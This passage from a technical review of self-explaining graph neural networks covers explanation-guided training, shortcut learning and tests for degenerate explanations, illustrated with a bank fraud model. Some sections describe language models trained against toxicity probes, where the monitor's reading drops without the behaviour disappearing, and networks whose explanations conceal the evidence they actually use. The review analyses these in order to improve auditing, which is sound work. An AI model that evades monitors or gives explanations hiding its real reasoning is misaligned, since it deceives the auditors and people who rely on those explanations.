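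Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) make the most careful comparison in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, with three backbones and ten seeds for each. They studied networks for point clouds, such as the positions of atoms or particle-detector hits, which become graphs when nearby points are joined. One self-explaining method, LRI-Gaussian, limits information by adding learned amounts of noise. On three of the datasets, its accuracy was within a point of ordinary training in eight of nine comparisons and 2 points higher in the ninth. CIGA, which looks for patterns that stay predictive in different environments, lost 10 to 15 points on the molecular dataset SynMol.

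Their results also include a failure that ROC-AUC alone would not reveal. On the particle dataset ActsTrack, with the EGNN backbone, the self-explaining method VGIB had a ROC-AUC of 96.7, not far below the plain network's 98.7, but its accuracy was 49%, against 95% for the plain network. VGIB still ranked most cases correctly, but its scores had shifted so that the usual cut-off no longer separated the classes. A bank that replaced its fraud model with such a network would need to reset its threshold, or it could flag far too many accounts or far too few.

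### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of cases, as the bounds given earlier imply. If a bank with a million accounts replaced a plain network with an equally accurate self-explaining one, up to 100,000 decisions could change. In that extreme case, the new network would correct 50,000 old mistakes and make 50,000 new ones.

Accuracy figures therefore give only a range for the disagreement. For the EGNN backbone, the average accuracies that Zhu, Miao and colleagues report imply these limits:

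| Dataset | Plain | LRI-Gaussian | Fewest disagreements per million | Most disagreements per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynMol | 99.45% | 99.08% | 3,700 | 14,700 |
| ActsTrack | 94.85% | 95.67% | 8,200 | 94,800 |
| Tau3Mu | 82.52% | 83.07% | 5,500 | 344,100 |

On SynMol, accuracy is near-perfect, so the two networks can disagree on only a small share of cases. On Tau3Mu, another particle dataset, their accuracies differ by about half a percentage point, but they could disagree on anywhere from 0.6% to 34% of cases.

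Some evidence suggests that LRI changes what a network responds to even when accuracy barely moves. Zhu, Miao and colleagues applied the same post-hoc explainers to plain and LRI-trained networks. On SynMol, Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, scored 76 on plain networks and 86 on LRI-Gaussian ones at finding the atoms that determine the label, where 50 is chance. But PGExplainer's score on the same dataset fell from 72 to 42, so their figures don't fully support their conclusion that explanations improve with any post-hoc method.

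Any disagreement must also be larger than the disagreement between networks trained with different random seeds before it can be attributed to the explanation step. Klabunde and Lemmerich measured how much retrained GNNs disagreed, relative to the minimum and maximum that their accuracies allowed. On average, the disagreement was 4% to 25% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, depending on the dataset and network. For two networks that are each 95% accurate, that would be 4,000 to 25,000 disagreements per million decisions. This is a rough guide, because most of their datasets have more than two classes and most of their networks were less accurate. Still, a bank that found 10,000 changed decisions per million after adding an explanation step would have little reason to attribute them to that step.

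Seeds can matter much more on harder tasks. On a network of computer products from Amazon, GCNs were about 81% accurate, and pairs disagreed on 10.5% of products. Klabunde and Lemmerich also found that higher dropout tended to go with more disagreement, while predictions for central nodes were more stable. GSAT's random removal of edges resembles dropout, so it might make a network less stable from seed to seed. The accuracy figures on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5 are consistent with this, since the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points for the plain GIN and 5.9 for GSAT.

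A bank should therefore measure the seed variation of both kinds of network. For a yes-or-no prediction, there is a simple way to separate it from the effect of the explanation step. For a given account, let a be the share of plain networks that flag it and b the share of self-explaining ones. Two plain networks disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two self-explaining ones with probability 2b(1 − b), and one of each with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

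excess disagreement = (a − b)²

Averaged over all accounts, the excess is zero only if plain and self-explaining networks flag any given account equally often. Suppose two plain networks disagree on 3% of accounts, and so do two self-explaining ones. If a plain network and a self-explaining one also disagree on 3%, the explanation step has no measurable effect on how often the bank flags any account. If they disagree on 7%, the excess is 4%, or 40,000 accounts in a million, and different seeds cannot account for it.

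## Does training towards chosen explanations change which features are learned?

Training a network towards chosen explanations can change which features it learns. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a misleading clue in the training data, penalise the network for responding to it, then test the network on data where the clue no longer predicts the right answer. The penalty usually raises accuracy on that data, although for GNNs the gains vary a lot between training runs.

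Explanation-guided training adds an explanation term to the loss. This term has to act on a measurement, such as a gradient, of how much the model relies on a feature, and that measurement can improve while the model continues to rely on the same feature.

### Moving weight off a shortcut

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a penalty that recent work on GNNs still uses. An annotator marks the inputs that should not matter, and the loss penalises the network's gradients at those inputs:

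L = −Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ Σ ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + a small penalty on large weights

Here ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. A_nd is 1 if the annotator forbade input d for that example and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging the gradients of relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

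A bank's fraud model might have two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the account contains a loop of payments and −1 otherwise. The second, x₂, measures night-time activity and equals 2 for every fraudulent account in the training data and −2 for every honest one. The bank knows that this night-time pattern is an accident of how it collected the data. The model computes a score, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and applies the sigmoid to z to get the probability of fraud, p.

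Both inputs predict the label perfectly, so accuracy does not favour either one. But the gradient of the task loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the size of its input, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁. If training stops when a fraudulent account scores 3, then w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 1.2, and night-time activity contributes 2.4 of the 3 points.

Now suppose the bank forbids x₂ and continues training. For this model the penalty is λ·w₂²(1 − 2p)², which is 1.18λ at the current weights. With λ = 0.1, the gradient of the total loss is about −0.02 for w₁ and 0.15 for w₂, so the next step raises w₁ and lowers w₂. Further training gradually shifts the weight to the loop. If all of it shifts, so that w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, the model gives exactly the same probabilities on the training accounts as before, and the total loss falls from 0.17 to 0.05.

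The choice of λ matters because the penalty also disappears at p = 0.5. With λ = 1, the first step would lower both weights and make the model less sure of every prediction. Ross and colleagues found that a network trained with too large a λ does no better than guessing. Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ, since the validation data may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the penalty are about the same size.

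Real networks also tend to favour the easy clue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the true rule depends on a combination of two inputs, but a simpler feature also happens to predict the label. During training, the simpler feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it.

### What the penalty did in practice

Ross and colleagues first tried the penalty on tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised gradients at the corners, the network switched to the top-middle rule, though over a wide range of penalty settings it used a mixture of both.

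The switch normally took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some annotated images.

They then added a grey square to one corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy fell from 96% on the normal digits to 55%. Penalising gradients inside the square restored it to the normal level. Here the penalty almost certainly changed which features the network learned, because a network that still relied on the square would have kept making mistakes.

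In a variant that needs no annotator, Ross and colleagues trained a network, then trained another that was penalised for relying on the inputs with the largest gradients in the first, and repeated the process. On the coloured images, the second network learned the second rule, and the third learned nothing useful because there were only two rules. The penalty can therefore select among accurate models that rely on different evidence.

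### A zero gradient can hide the same shortcut

The penalty looks only at the slope of the function at the training points. In the fraud example, a network could replace 1.2x₂ with 2.4 × clip(x₂), where clip limits its input to the range from −1 to 1. Every training account has x₂ at 2 or −2, where this function is perfectly flat:

| Score | Penalty, before multiplying by λ | Fraud probability, loop and night activity | Fraud probability, loop but no night activity |
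|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6x₁ + 1.2x₂ | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 3x₁ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.6x₁ + 2.4 × clip(x₂) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The last two models have the same penalty and make the same predictions on the training data, but only one has stopped using the shortcut. The bank can find out which by testing both on an account where the loop and the night-time activity indicate different labels.

A feature's role has changed if the model's predictions respond differently when only that feature varies. If a gradient, a probe's result or an explainer's score has changed but that response has not, only the measurement has changed.

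*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows the problem in a classifier trained with a gradient penalty and only weak smoothing of the parameters. The decision boundary did not depend on the forbidden feature locally but still curved with it overall. Strong smoothing fixed this, as did a method that limits how far the output can move as the forbidden feature varies over a range. Methods of that kind work less well when there are many forbidden features, and the paper reports its largest gains from combining them with a penalty.

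*Right for Better Reasons* raises the related objection that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how a change in the training data would affect the model.

### Planted shortcuts in graphs

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, adapted the penalty to graphs. Their annotations mark whole nodes as relevant or irrelevant, and their explanation term is a ratio:

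L_expl = (squared gradients of the irrelevant nodes) / (squared gradients of all nodes)

The ratio prevents the network from lowering its penalty just by shrinking its weights. In the two-input fraud model, halving both weights cuts the original penalty from 1.18 to about 0.15, but the model still depends on night-time activity as much as before. The ratio stays at 1.44/(0.36 + 1.44) = 0.8, so the network can lower it only by shifting reliance to the relevant input.

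They tested the method on 1,000 random graphs of 50 coloured nodes. A small attached shape determined each graph's class, but in the training graphs an extra purple or cyan node also gave the class away. To make this shortcut tempting, they gave the extra colours a feature value of 100 instead of 1. The test graphs had no such nodes. Accuracy on them, over five runs each, was as follows (GraphSAGE is another standard GNN design):

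| Network | Ordinary training | Explanation-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60% ± 11 | 71% ± 21 |
| GIN | 53% ± 4 | 74% ± 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 57% ± 14 | 71% ± 18 |
| GAT | 51% ± 4 | 74% ± 19 |

With two classes, guessing gives 50%, so the unguided GIN and GAT had learned almost nothing except the shortcut. Guidance helped every design on average, but a standard deviation of around 20 points suggests that some guided runs came close to solving the task while others stayed near chance. For the GCN, the gain is only about as large as its standard error. A single guided GCN could easily still follow the shortcut.

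The effect was smaller on digits converted to graphs, where colours in two corners revealed the digit during training. Guidance raised the GCN's accuracy from 26% to 31% and the GAT's from 23% to 25%, but left GraphSAGE's at about 31%. The best guided network, a GIN, reached 33%. Its unguided accuracy appears as 0.20%, probably meaning the fraction 0.20, or 20%, since guessing among ten digits gives about 10%. In the earlier tests by Chen, Bian and colleagues, a plain GIN was 96% accurate on digit graphs without planted colours. The datasets differ, but the gap suggests that the guided networks were far from learning the true rule, unlike Ross and colleagues' network on its decoy digits.

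Annotating every training graph takes a lot of work, so Younesian and colleagues also tried annotating only the most informative ones. The most reliable strategy was to pick graphs where the network's gradients were concentrated on a few nodes, on the theory that a very confident explanation often points to a shortcut. They describe the loss in accuracy as relatively small when less than a fifth of the graphs are annotated. That is fair for the digits, but on the coloured graphs this strategy scored 7 to 24 points below full annotation. Part of that gap may be because the training graphs in those runs had up to 25 shortcut nodes instead of one.

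They also warn that correcting an explanation may not help if the explanation misdescribes the network. For GNNs, feature gradients are also an incomplete measure of a neighbour's influence. A GCN scales its messages by neighbour counts, so an irrelevant neighbour can affect the prediction even if the gradient for its features is zero.

### Grading explanations by how well they guide training

Natural shortcuts are subtler than a purple node. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) tested whether guidance helps a GNN cope with graphs that differ from its training data in size or composition. They then used the result to score explainers. If an explanation identifies what determines the label, a network trained to rely on it should do better on unfamiliar graphs.

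The Explanation-Generalization Score for an explainer E is

EGS(E) = 100% × (accuracy of the network guided by E − accuracy of a plain network) / accuracy of the plain network

with both accuracies measured on unfamiliar graphs and averaged over the classes. If guidance raises accuracy from 70% to 77%, the score is 10.

The experiment worked like this:

1. Divide a dataset into four groups by some property, such as molecular weight.
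2. Train a plain GNN on one group and explain its predictions.
3. Turn the explanations into a list of relevant nodes for each graph.
4. Train a new GNN on the same group, using Ross and colleagues' penalty on all the other nodes.
5. Compare the two networks on the remaining three groups.

The study used two synthetic datasets, where the label depends on whether a graph contains triangles or pentagons, and two datasets of molecules. It guided training with explanations from eight explainers (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask and five gradient methods) and, separately, with the correct explanations, which came from the design of the synthetic graphs or from experts' annotations of the molecules. Across four GNN designs and repeated splits, the study trained 11,200 models.

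Guidance from the correct explanations produced a positive score in all 32 comparisons in the main results table, which used GATs. The scores for mutagenic molecules ranged from 2.7 to 10.4 when molecular weight separated the groups, and from 3.1 to 10.6 when the number of triangles did. Some of the 32 scores were negligible, and the smallest was 0.01.

The 32 wins are weaker evidence than they appear, because Zhang and colleagues report the largest gain over the three remaining groups. If guidance had no effect and each gain were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the largest of three would still be positive seven times out of eight, so on average 28 of the 32 would be positive by chance.

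The same rule makes their negative scores more informative, since a negative maximum means that guidance did harm on all three groups. These scores show that guidance can change what a network learns for the worse. GIN's score was negative on two of the four splits of a dataset about fluoride and carbonyl groups, even with the experts' annotations. Guidance based on Input×Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value, also did harm on two splits of the mutagenic molecules.

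The explainers' masks generally helped less than the correct explanations. On the triangle dataset, many scored exactly zero because the method reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected fragment, which was often just three nodes in a row. Such a fragment occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and the penalty had no effect, which made the "guided" network equivalent to an unguided one.

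Ranking explainers by EGS can penalize accurate ones. If the plain network relies on a shortcut and an explainer correctly identifies it, guidance strengthens the shortcut. The new network then does badly on unfamiliar graphs, and the explainer gets a low score. Like GInX-Eval, EGS measures how much an explanation helps a newly trained model, not how faithful it is to the current one.

The same issue affects methods that guide a GNN with its own explanations. *Towards Training GNNs using Explanation Directed Message Passing* (2022) uses explanations to direct messages between nodes, and Zhang and colleagues object that guidance from post-hoc explanations could amplify a model's biases. *MEGAN* avoids this by training towards reference explanations from outside the model. *SCL-GNN* (2026) builds Grad-CAM into its training loss to steer the network away from spurious features. GSAT and DIR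 discourage reliance on the background without annotations.

### Adversarial training changes explanations too

A training method can change what explainers find even if its loss never mentions explanations. Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*, trained GCNs on node features that they had altered slightly in whichever direction hurt the network most:

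minimise over θ: L(X) + λ · max over φ of L(X + φ), with no entry of φ larger than ε

For small ε, the second loss is roughly L(X) + ε · Σ|∂L/∂x|, so adversarial training resembles a gradient penalty on every input instead of only selected inputs.

The task was to tell 402 explosive molecules from 2,524 pharmaceutical ones. There were no correct explanations to compare against, so Loveland and colleagues compared each explanation with one from an untrained network that had random weights. If the two are very similar, the explanation has little to do with what the network learned. After adversarial training that altered the input features, the average correlation between the two fell from 0.50 to 0.41 for plain gradients but stayed at 0.47 for Grad-CAM. When they altered the last hidden layer instead, neither method improved.

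A chemist compared the explanations blind on 50 molecules and preferred plain gradients from the adversarially trained network in 84.6% of choices. The chemist noted that these gradients covered whole nitro groups, which are common in explosives, while the other explanations were scattered. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points.

The network clearly changed, but this evidence doesn't show whether it began using different atoms. It may have relied on nitro groups all along, and adversarial training may only have smoothed its gradients, making that reliance easier to see. Deleting nitro groups from the molecules and comparing how each network's predictions change would help distinguish these possibilities.

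The benefit also depended on the explainer. In a second test, on a network of 3,783 Bitcoin accounts, adversarial training made little difference to how precisely GNNExplainer found the known explanations. Loveland and colleagues suggest that the training should disturb the same part of the graph that the explainer examines. In this test, GNNExplainer was used to identify edges, not node features.

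### Training language models with probes

Researchers can use an internal measurement of a language model as the training signal. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers, as input and estimates whether a property is present. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes to detect toxic responses in Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model, and used them in two ways.

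One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and the probe's scores decided which was best and which was worst. The other was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss:

L_total = L_language + λ · p_probe

To check how the training had affected the activations, Wehner and Fritz tested them with probes that had not been used in it, and also trained new probes on the finished model. The table gives the share of toxic responses to 100 prompts and the probes' ROC-AUC. Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic.

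| Training | Toxic responses | Separate probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The probes' effect depended heavily on the training method. They cut toxicity by more than a third with DPO, but with fine-tuning they only slightly limited the rise caused by the toxic training data. The fine-tuning effect is also uncertain, because it amounts to three responses in 100, and a separate run without a probe gave 40% instead of 38%. All the results come from a single random seed.

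Optimising a model against a monitor can lower the monitor's reading without removing the behaviour it was built to detect. In the fine-tuning runs, the ROC-AUC of the probe used for training fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but a newly trained probe scored 0.97, so the information about toxicity was still in the activations.

The DPO results are harder to interpret. The model wrote fewer toxic responses, yet probes could still distinguish toxic responses from harmless ones almost perfectly. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO may preserve this distinction because the model needs it to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. They can't determine whether the training removed toxic reasoning or left it in place while making the output polite. The lowest probe accuracy came from the run that used no probe in training, so a fall in a probe's accuracy does not by itself show that a model has learned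 to evade the probe.

### Editing what preference data rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use interpretability tools before training as well as during it. They examine preference data, which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, to predict what a model will learn from it. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable topics or styles. If a feature is more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, training will probably strengthen it.

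For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolci, a public preference dataset, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about behaviour on particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² = 0.58).

The same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measured changes, so a high R² could partly reflect what it happens to detect. Separate tests of behaviour are better evidence. The analysis predicted that Dolci would teach models to comply with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer unsafe requests on standard safety benchmarks.

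Bhalla and colleagues then tried to block or strengthen particular lessons by filtering the data, changing the prompts, adjusting activations during training, or changing the reward. The last of these closely resembles the explanation penalty for GNNs. If s(x, y) measures how strongly response y to prompt x shows an unwanted feature, the new reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

In theory, the best policy under a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r/β), where π₀ is the model before training and β limits how far training can move the policy from π₀. Subtracting λs from the reward therefore divides each response's weight by exp(λs/β), which cancels the incentive to show the feature.

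Changing the reward worked best for safeguards. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The benchmarks measure responses, not activations, so this is good evidence that the models' behaviour really changed.

The change was often broader than intended, though. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model also used fewer emoji, tables and other decorations. Many of their measurements apparently tracked a general "decorated style" rather than that habit. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had a weaker effect. Similarly, a bank that penalises reliance on night-time payments may also weaken a fraud model's response to other kinds of timing that matter.

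The methods targeted four behaviours: flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and invented links on sensitive topics. The best method reduced all four on average, but some barely changed, and only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. Flattery was already common before the preference training, and the data contained few examples from which the model could learn not to flatter.

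Training can also affect the measuring tool. In one experiment, researchers steered the model towards refusal during training by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Afterwards, the same vector had less effect on the model's refusals, and a newly computed vector was also somewhat weaker. Applying the vector to the rejected responses instead of the chosen ones largely avoided this.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readings

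If training can change a measurement without changing behaviour, then measurements of models that behave alike should sometimes differ greatly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small language models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. Researchers use such models, called "model organisms", to test whether interpretability tools can discover a hidden behaviour.

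Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give models quirks, and adjusted each method so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How often the tools found a quirk varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

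The largest differences appeared in another 96 models that learned their quirks by imitating other models' responses. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on the imitators, although the researchers had again tried to match how often the quirk appeared. The rate was 5.6% for imitators of models trained with DPO.

Random variation in training is unlikely to explain these gaps. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the readings changed little. However, they retrained only these models, whose quirk was generally hard to detect. The models had about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models or more serious behaviour.

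In this study, the reading fell from 41% to 16% while the behaviour stayed at about the same strength. Anyone judging explanation-guided training by the reading alone would see that fall as a great success. A reading is easier to interpret alongside a test of the behaviour itself, on inputs chosen to bring it out, such as the account with a loop of payments but no night-time activity.

The tools also worked best when Szablewski and colleagues compared each model's activations with those of the model it came from. That comparison requires a copy the developer saved before the guided training, so an outside auditor given only the finished model cannot make it.

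## Does a network trained to explain itself report what it uses?

A network trained to explain itself does not always report what it uses. In a self-explaining GNN, the classifier receives only the subgraph that the extractor selects. That subgraph may still omit the reason for the prediction, because the extractor processes the whole graph before it selects anything. It can compute the answer from nodes that it then leaves out, and convey the answer to the classifier through its choice of subgraph.

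Researchers had reason to doubt these explanations before anyone described this failure precisely. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several self-explaining GNNs and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) adds that in the 2023 tests, the classifiers of popular designs seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

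### Red, blue, green and violet

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*. They built a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes joined at random. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no edges and don't affect the class.

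The following self-explaining network classifies every graph correctly:

- The extractor selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier returns 1 for the violet node, 0 for the green node and 0.5 for anything else.

Given a graph with 55 blue nodes and 40 red ones, the extractor selects the violet node, the classifier returns 1, and the user is told that the graph is in class 1 because of its violet node. This can't be how the network reached its answer, because every graph has a violet node and a green node, and a network that used only those two would give every graph the same answer. The extractor compared the numbers of red and blue nodes, which are not part of the explanation.

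Azzolin, Teso and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation, one that encodes the predicted label but is unrelated to how the model infers it. The code is also arbitrary. Another network could use green for class 1 and violet for class 0 and be just as accurate, so the two networks could give the same explanation for opposite answers.

At a bank, the green and violet nodes might represent a monthly fee and an interest payment that appear in every account. The extractor could assess the risk of fraud from the customer's nationality, then select the fee for high-risk accounts and the interest payment for the rest. A flagged customer would be told that the monthly fee was the reason, and an auditor who read the explanations would find no mention of nationality.

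### Why the training loss allows it

The green and violet nodes form what Azzolin, Teso and colleagues call an anchor set, which contains one node for each class, all of which appear in every graph. They prove that if a dataset has an anchor set, five self-explaining designs achieve the optimal true risk when the extractor selects the anchor node z_y for each graph of class y and the classifier maps z_y back to y. The true risk is the average training loss, including penalties, over all the graphs that the data source could produce.

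The five designs are GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL. GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin share a penalty, and the graph with 55 blue nodes shows the reason for these three. At GSAT's usual r = 0.7, the degenerate network makes no errors and its only penalty is 0.36λ, for the one node it marks. An honest explanation that guarantees the answer needs 41 blue nodes, so that blue outnumbers the 40 red nodes whatever happens to the rest, and its penalty would be 14.6λ.

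SMGNN penalises the sum of the scores divided by the number of nodes, and also penalises scores between 0 and 1. The graph has 97 nodes, so the penalty is about 0.01λ for the violet node and 0.42λ for the honest explanation. CAL trains its classifier to predict the label from the explanation while making the rest of the graph uninformative. Its loss does not depend on the explanation's size, so it is the same for both explanations.

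The proof assumes that the label is a fixed function of the graph, so that the prediction loss can reach zero. It also assumes that the extractor is "hard", which means that it gives each node one of only two scores (0 or 1 in SMGNN, for example). Without this second assumption, SMGNN could reduce its loss further by giving the violet node a score of 0.01, provided that the classifier could detect so small a score. A score of 1 would then no longer be optimal for the violet node, but the new explanation would be just as uninformative.

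The proof also rules out empty explanations, because selecting nothing would be the simplest code. In practice, an extractor can come close to using this code. In one SMGNN training run on the coloured graphs, the network selected the green and violet nodes for class 0 and gave every node a score of zero for class 1.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues show that a weaker condition than an anchor set is enough. The uninformative pieces can be small subgraphs instead of single nodes, and no single piece has to appear in every graph. Each class needs its own collection of pieces, and every graph in that class must contain at least one of them. If no piece is larger than the honest explanation, the degenerate network's risk is no higher than the honest network's.

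The extractor must also be able to compute the label at the node it selects. In a GNN that only passes messages along edges, an isolated green node receives no information about the red and blue nodes, so its score cannot depend on them. The networks in the experiments could use this code because each layer also sums the representations of all nodes in the graph. If the uninformative nodes are connected to the rest of the graph, as carbon atoms are in a molecule, messages along edges may be enough.

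Finally, the theorem shows that a degenerate solution is among the best available, but not that training will find it. Other solutions may have the same loss, and training may stop at one of those instead.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Many standard measures would accept the green node as a good explanation. The green node alone is a graph with no red or blue nodes, which the network puts in class 0, so Fid− rates it as perfectly sufficient. Robust Fid− would also accept it, because deleting only edges leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes unchanged. Measures of necessity would accept it too, because the classifier returns 0.5 without the green node, which makes the node necessary to the classifier even though it has nothing to do with the task.

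Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation R and considers every graph between R and the full graph G:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( f(G), f(G′) )

Here f is the whole network, including the extractor, and d measures the difference between two outputs. A score of zero means that nothing outside the explanation can change the prediction by its absence. Trying every G′ is impossible, since the example graph has 96 nodes outside the explanation and thus about 10²⁹ ways to remove some of them. In practice, the test works like this:

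1. Keep every node and edge in the explanation.
2. Delete each of the other nodes with probability one half.
3. Delete each of the remaining edges outside the explanation with probability one half.
4. Run the whole network on the result.
5. Repeat 50 times and reject the explanation if the predicted class ever changes.

(For two classes, they also reject an explanation if a probability falls between 0.4 and 0.6.)

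For the graph with 55 blue and 40 red nodes, each random deletion has about a 7.5% chance of leaving at least as many red nodes as blue ones. The chance that this happens at least once in 50 attempts is about 98%, so EST would almost certainly reject the violet node. With 65 blue nodes and 30 red ones, the chance over 50 attempts is about 1%. EST therefore misses a degenerate explanation when the hidden evidence is overwhelming, because random deletions rarely overturn a large majority.

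To compare EST with older measures, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained networks to give degenerate explanations. A developer can plant such explanations on purpose, and in these tests doing so never lowered accuracy by more than about two percentage points. The researchers also trained networks to give complete explanations, which contain everything needed for the answer and which a good test should accept. The table shows the percentage of explanations each measure rejected, as a range over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. "Swap" is a measure that replaces everything outside the explanation with material from another graph of the same class.

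| Explanations | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate, coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Degenerate, digits as graphs | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Degenerate, molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Degenerate, tweets as graphs | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |
| Complete, coloured nodes | 1 | not tested | 0–1 | 76–93 | 1 |
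| Complete, digits as graphs | 1–22 | not tested | 1–15 | 35–86 | 1–7 |

EST is the only measure here that does well on every dataset. Swapping does slightly better on the molecules, but it also rejects most of the complete explanations, so its high figures partly reflect indiscriminate rejection. On the coloured graphs, swapping replaces one blue majority with another, so the prediction stays the same.

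The 48–49% detection rate on the coloured graphs is still poor. Large majorities probably account for many of the misses. In a test with GSAT, allowing more attempts raised the rate to about 65%, while the other measures stayed flat or levelled off at around 17%. A pass on one account is therefore weak evidence, so a bank that runs EST should look at the rate over many accounts.

EST can also reject an explanation for the wrong reason. The earlier network's fraud score depends on the number of payments as well as on a loop. If EST keeps the loop and deletes half of the other 18 payments, the fraud probability falls from 0.88 to 0.33. EST would then reject the loop, although only the loop separates fraudulent accounts from honest ones in that data. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept such false alarms because an auditor without access to the data can't tell whether an altered graph is unusual.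 They consider it worse to approve an explanation that conceals something.

The opposite weakness is that EST never penalises an explanation for being too long. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes, because there is nothing left to delete.

### What ordinary training produces

Degenerate explanations also appear when nobody plants them. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their normal losses, tuning the settings to encourage short explanations. They used the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity and a set of tweets, each with one comma and one full stop added as isolated nodes.

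| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fid− (%) | Rejected by robust Fid− (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Digits as graphs | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits as graphs | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
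| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Tweets as graphs | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tweets as graphs | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Tweets as graphs | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

DIR failed to learn the digits (20% accuracy) and the molecules (54%), so its explanations on those datasets were not worth testing.

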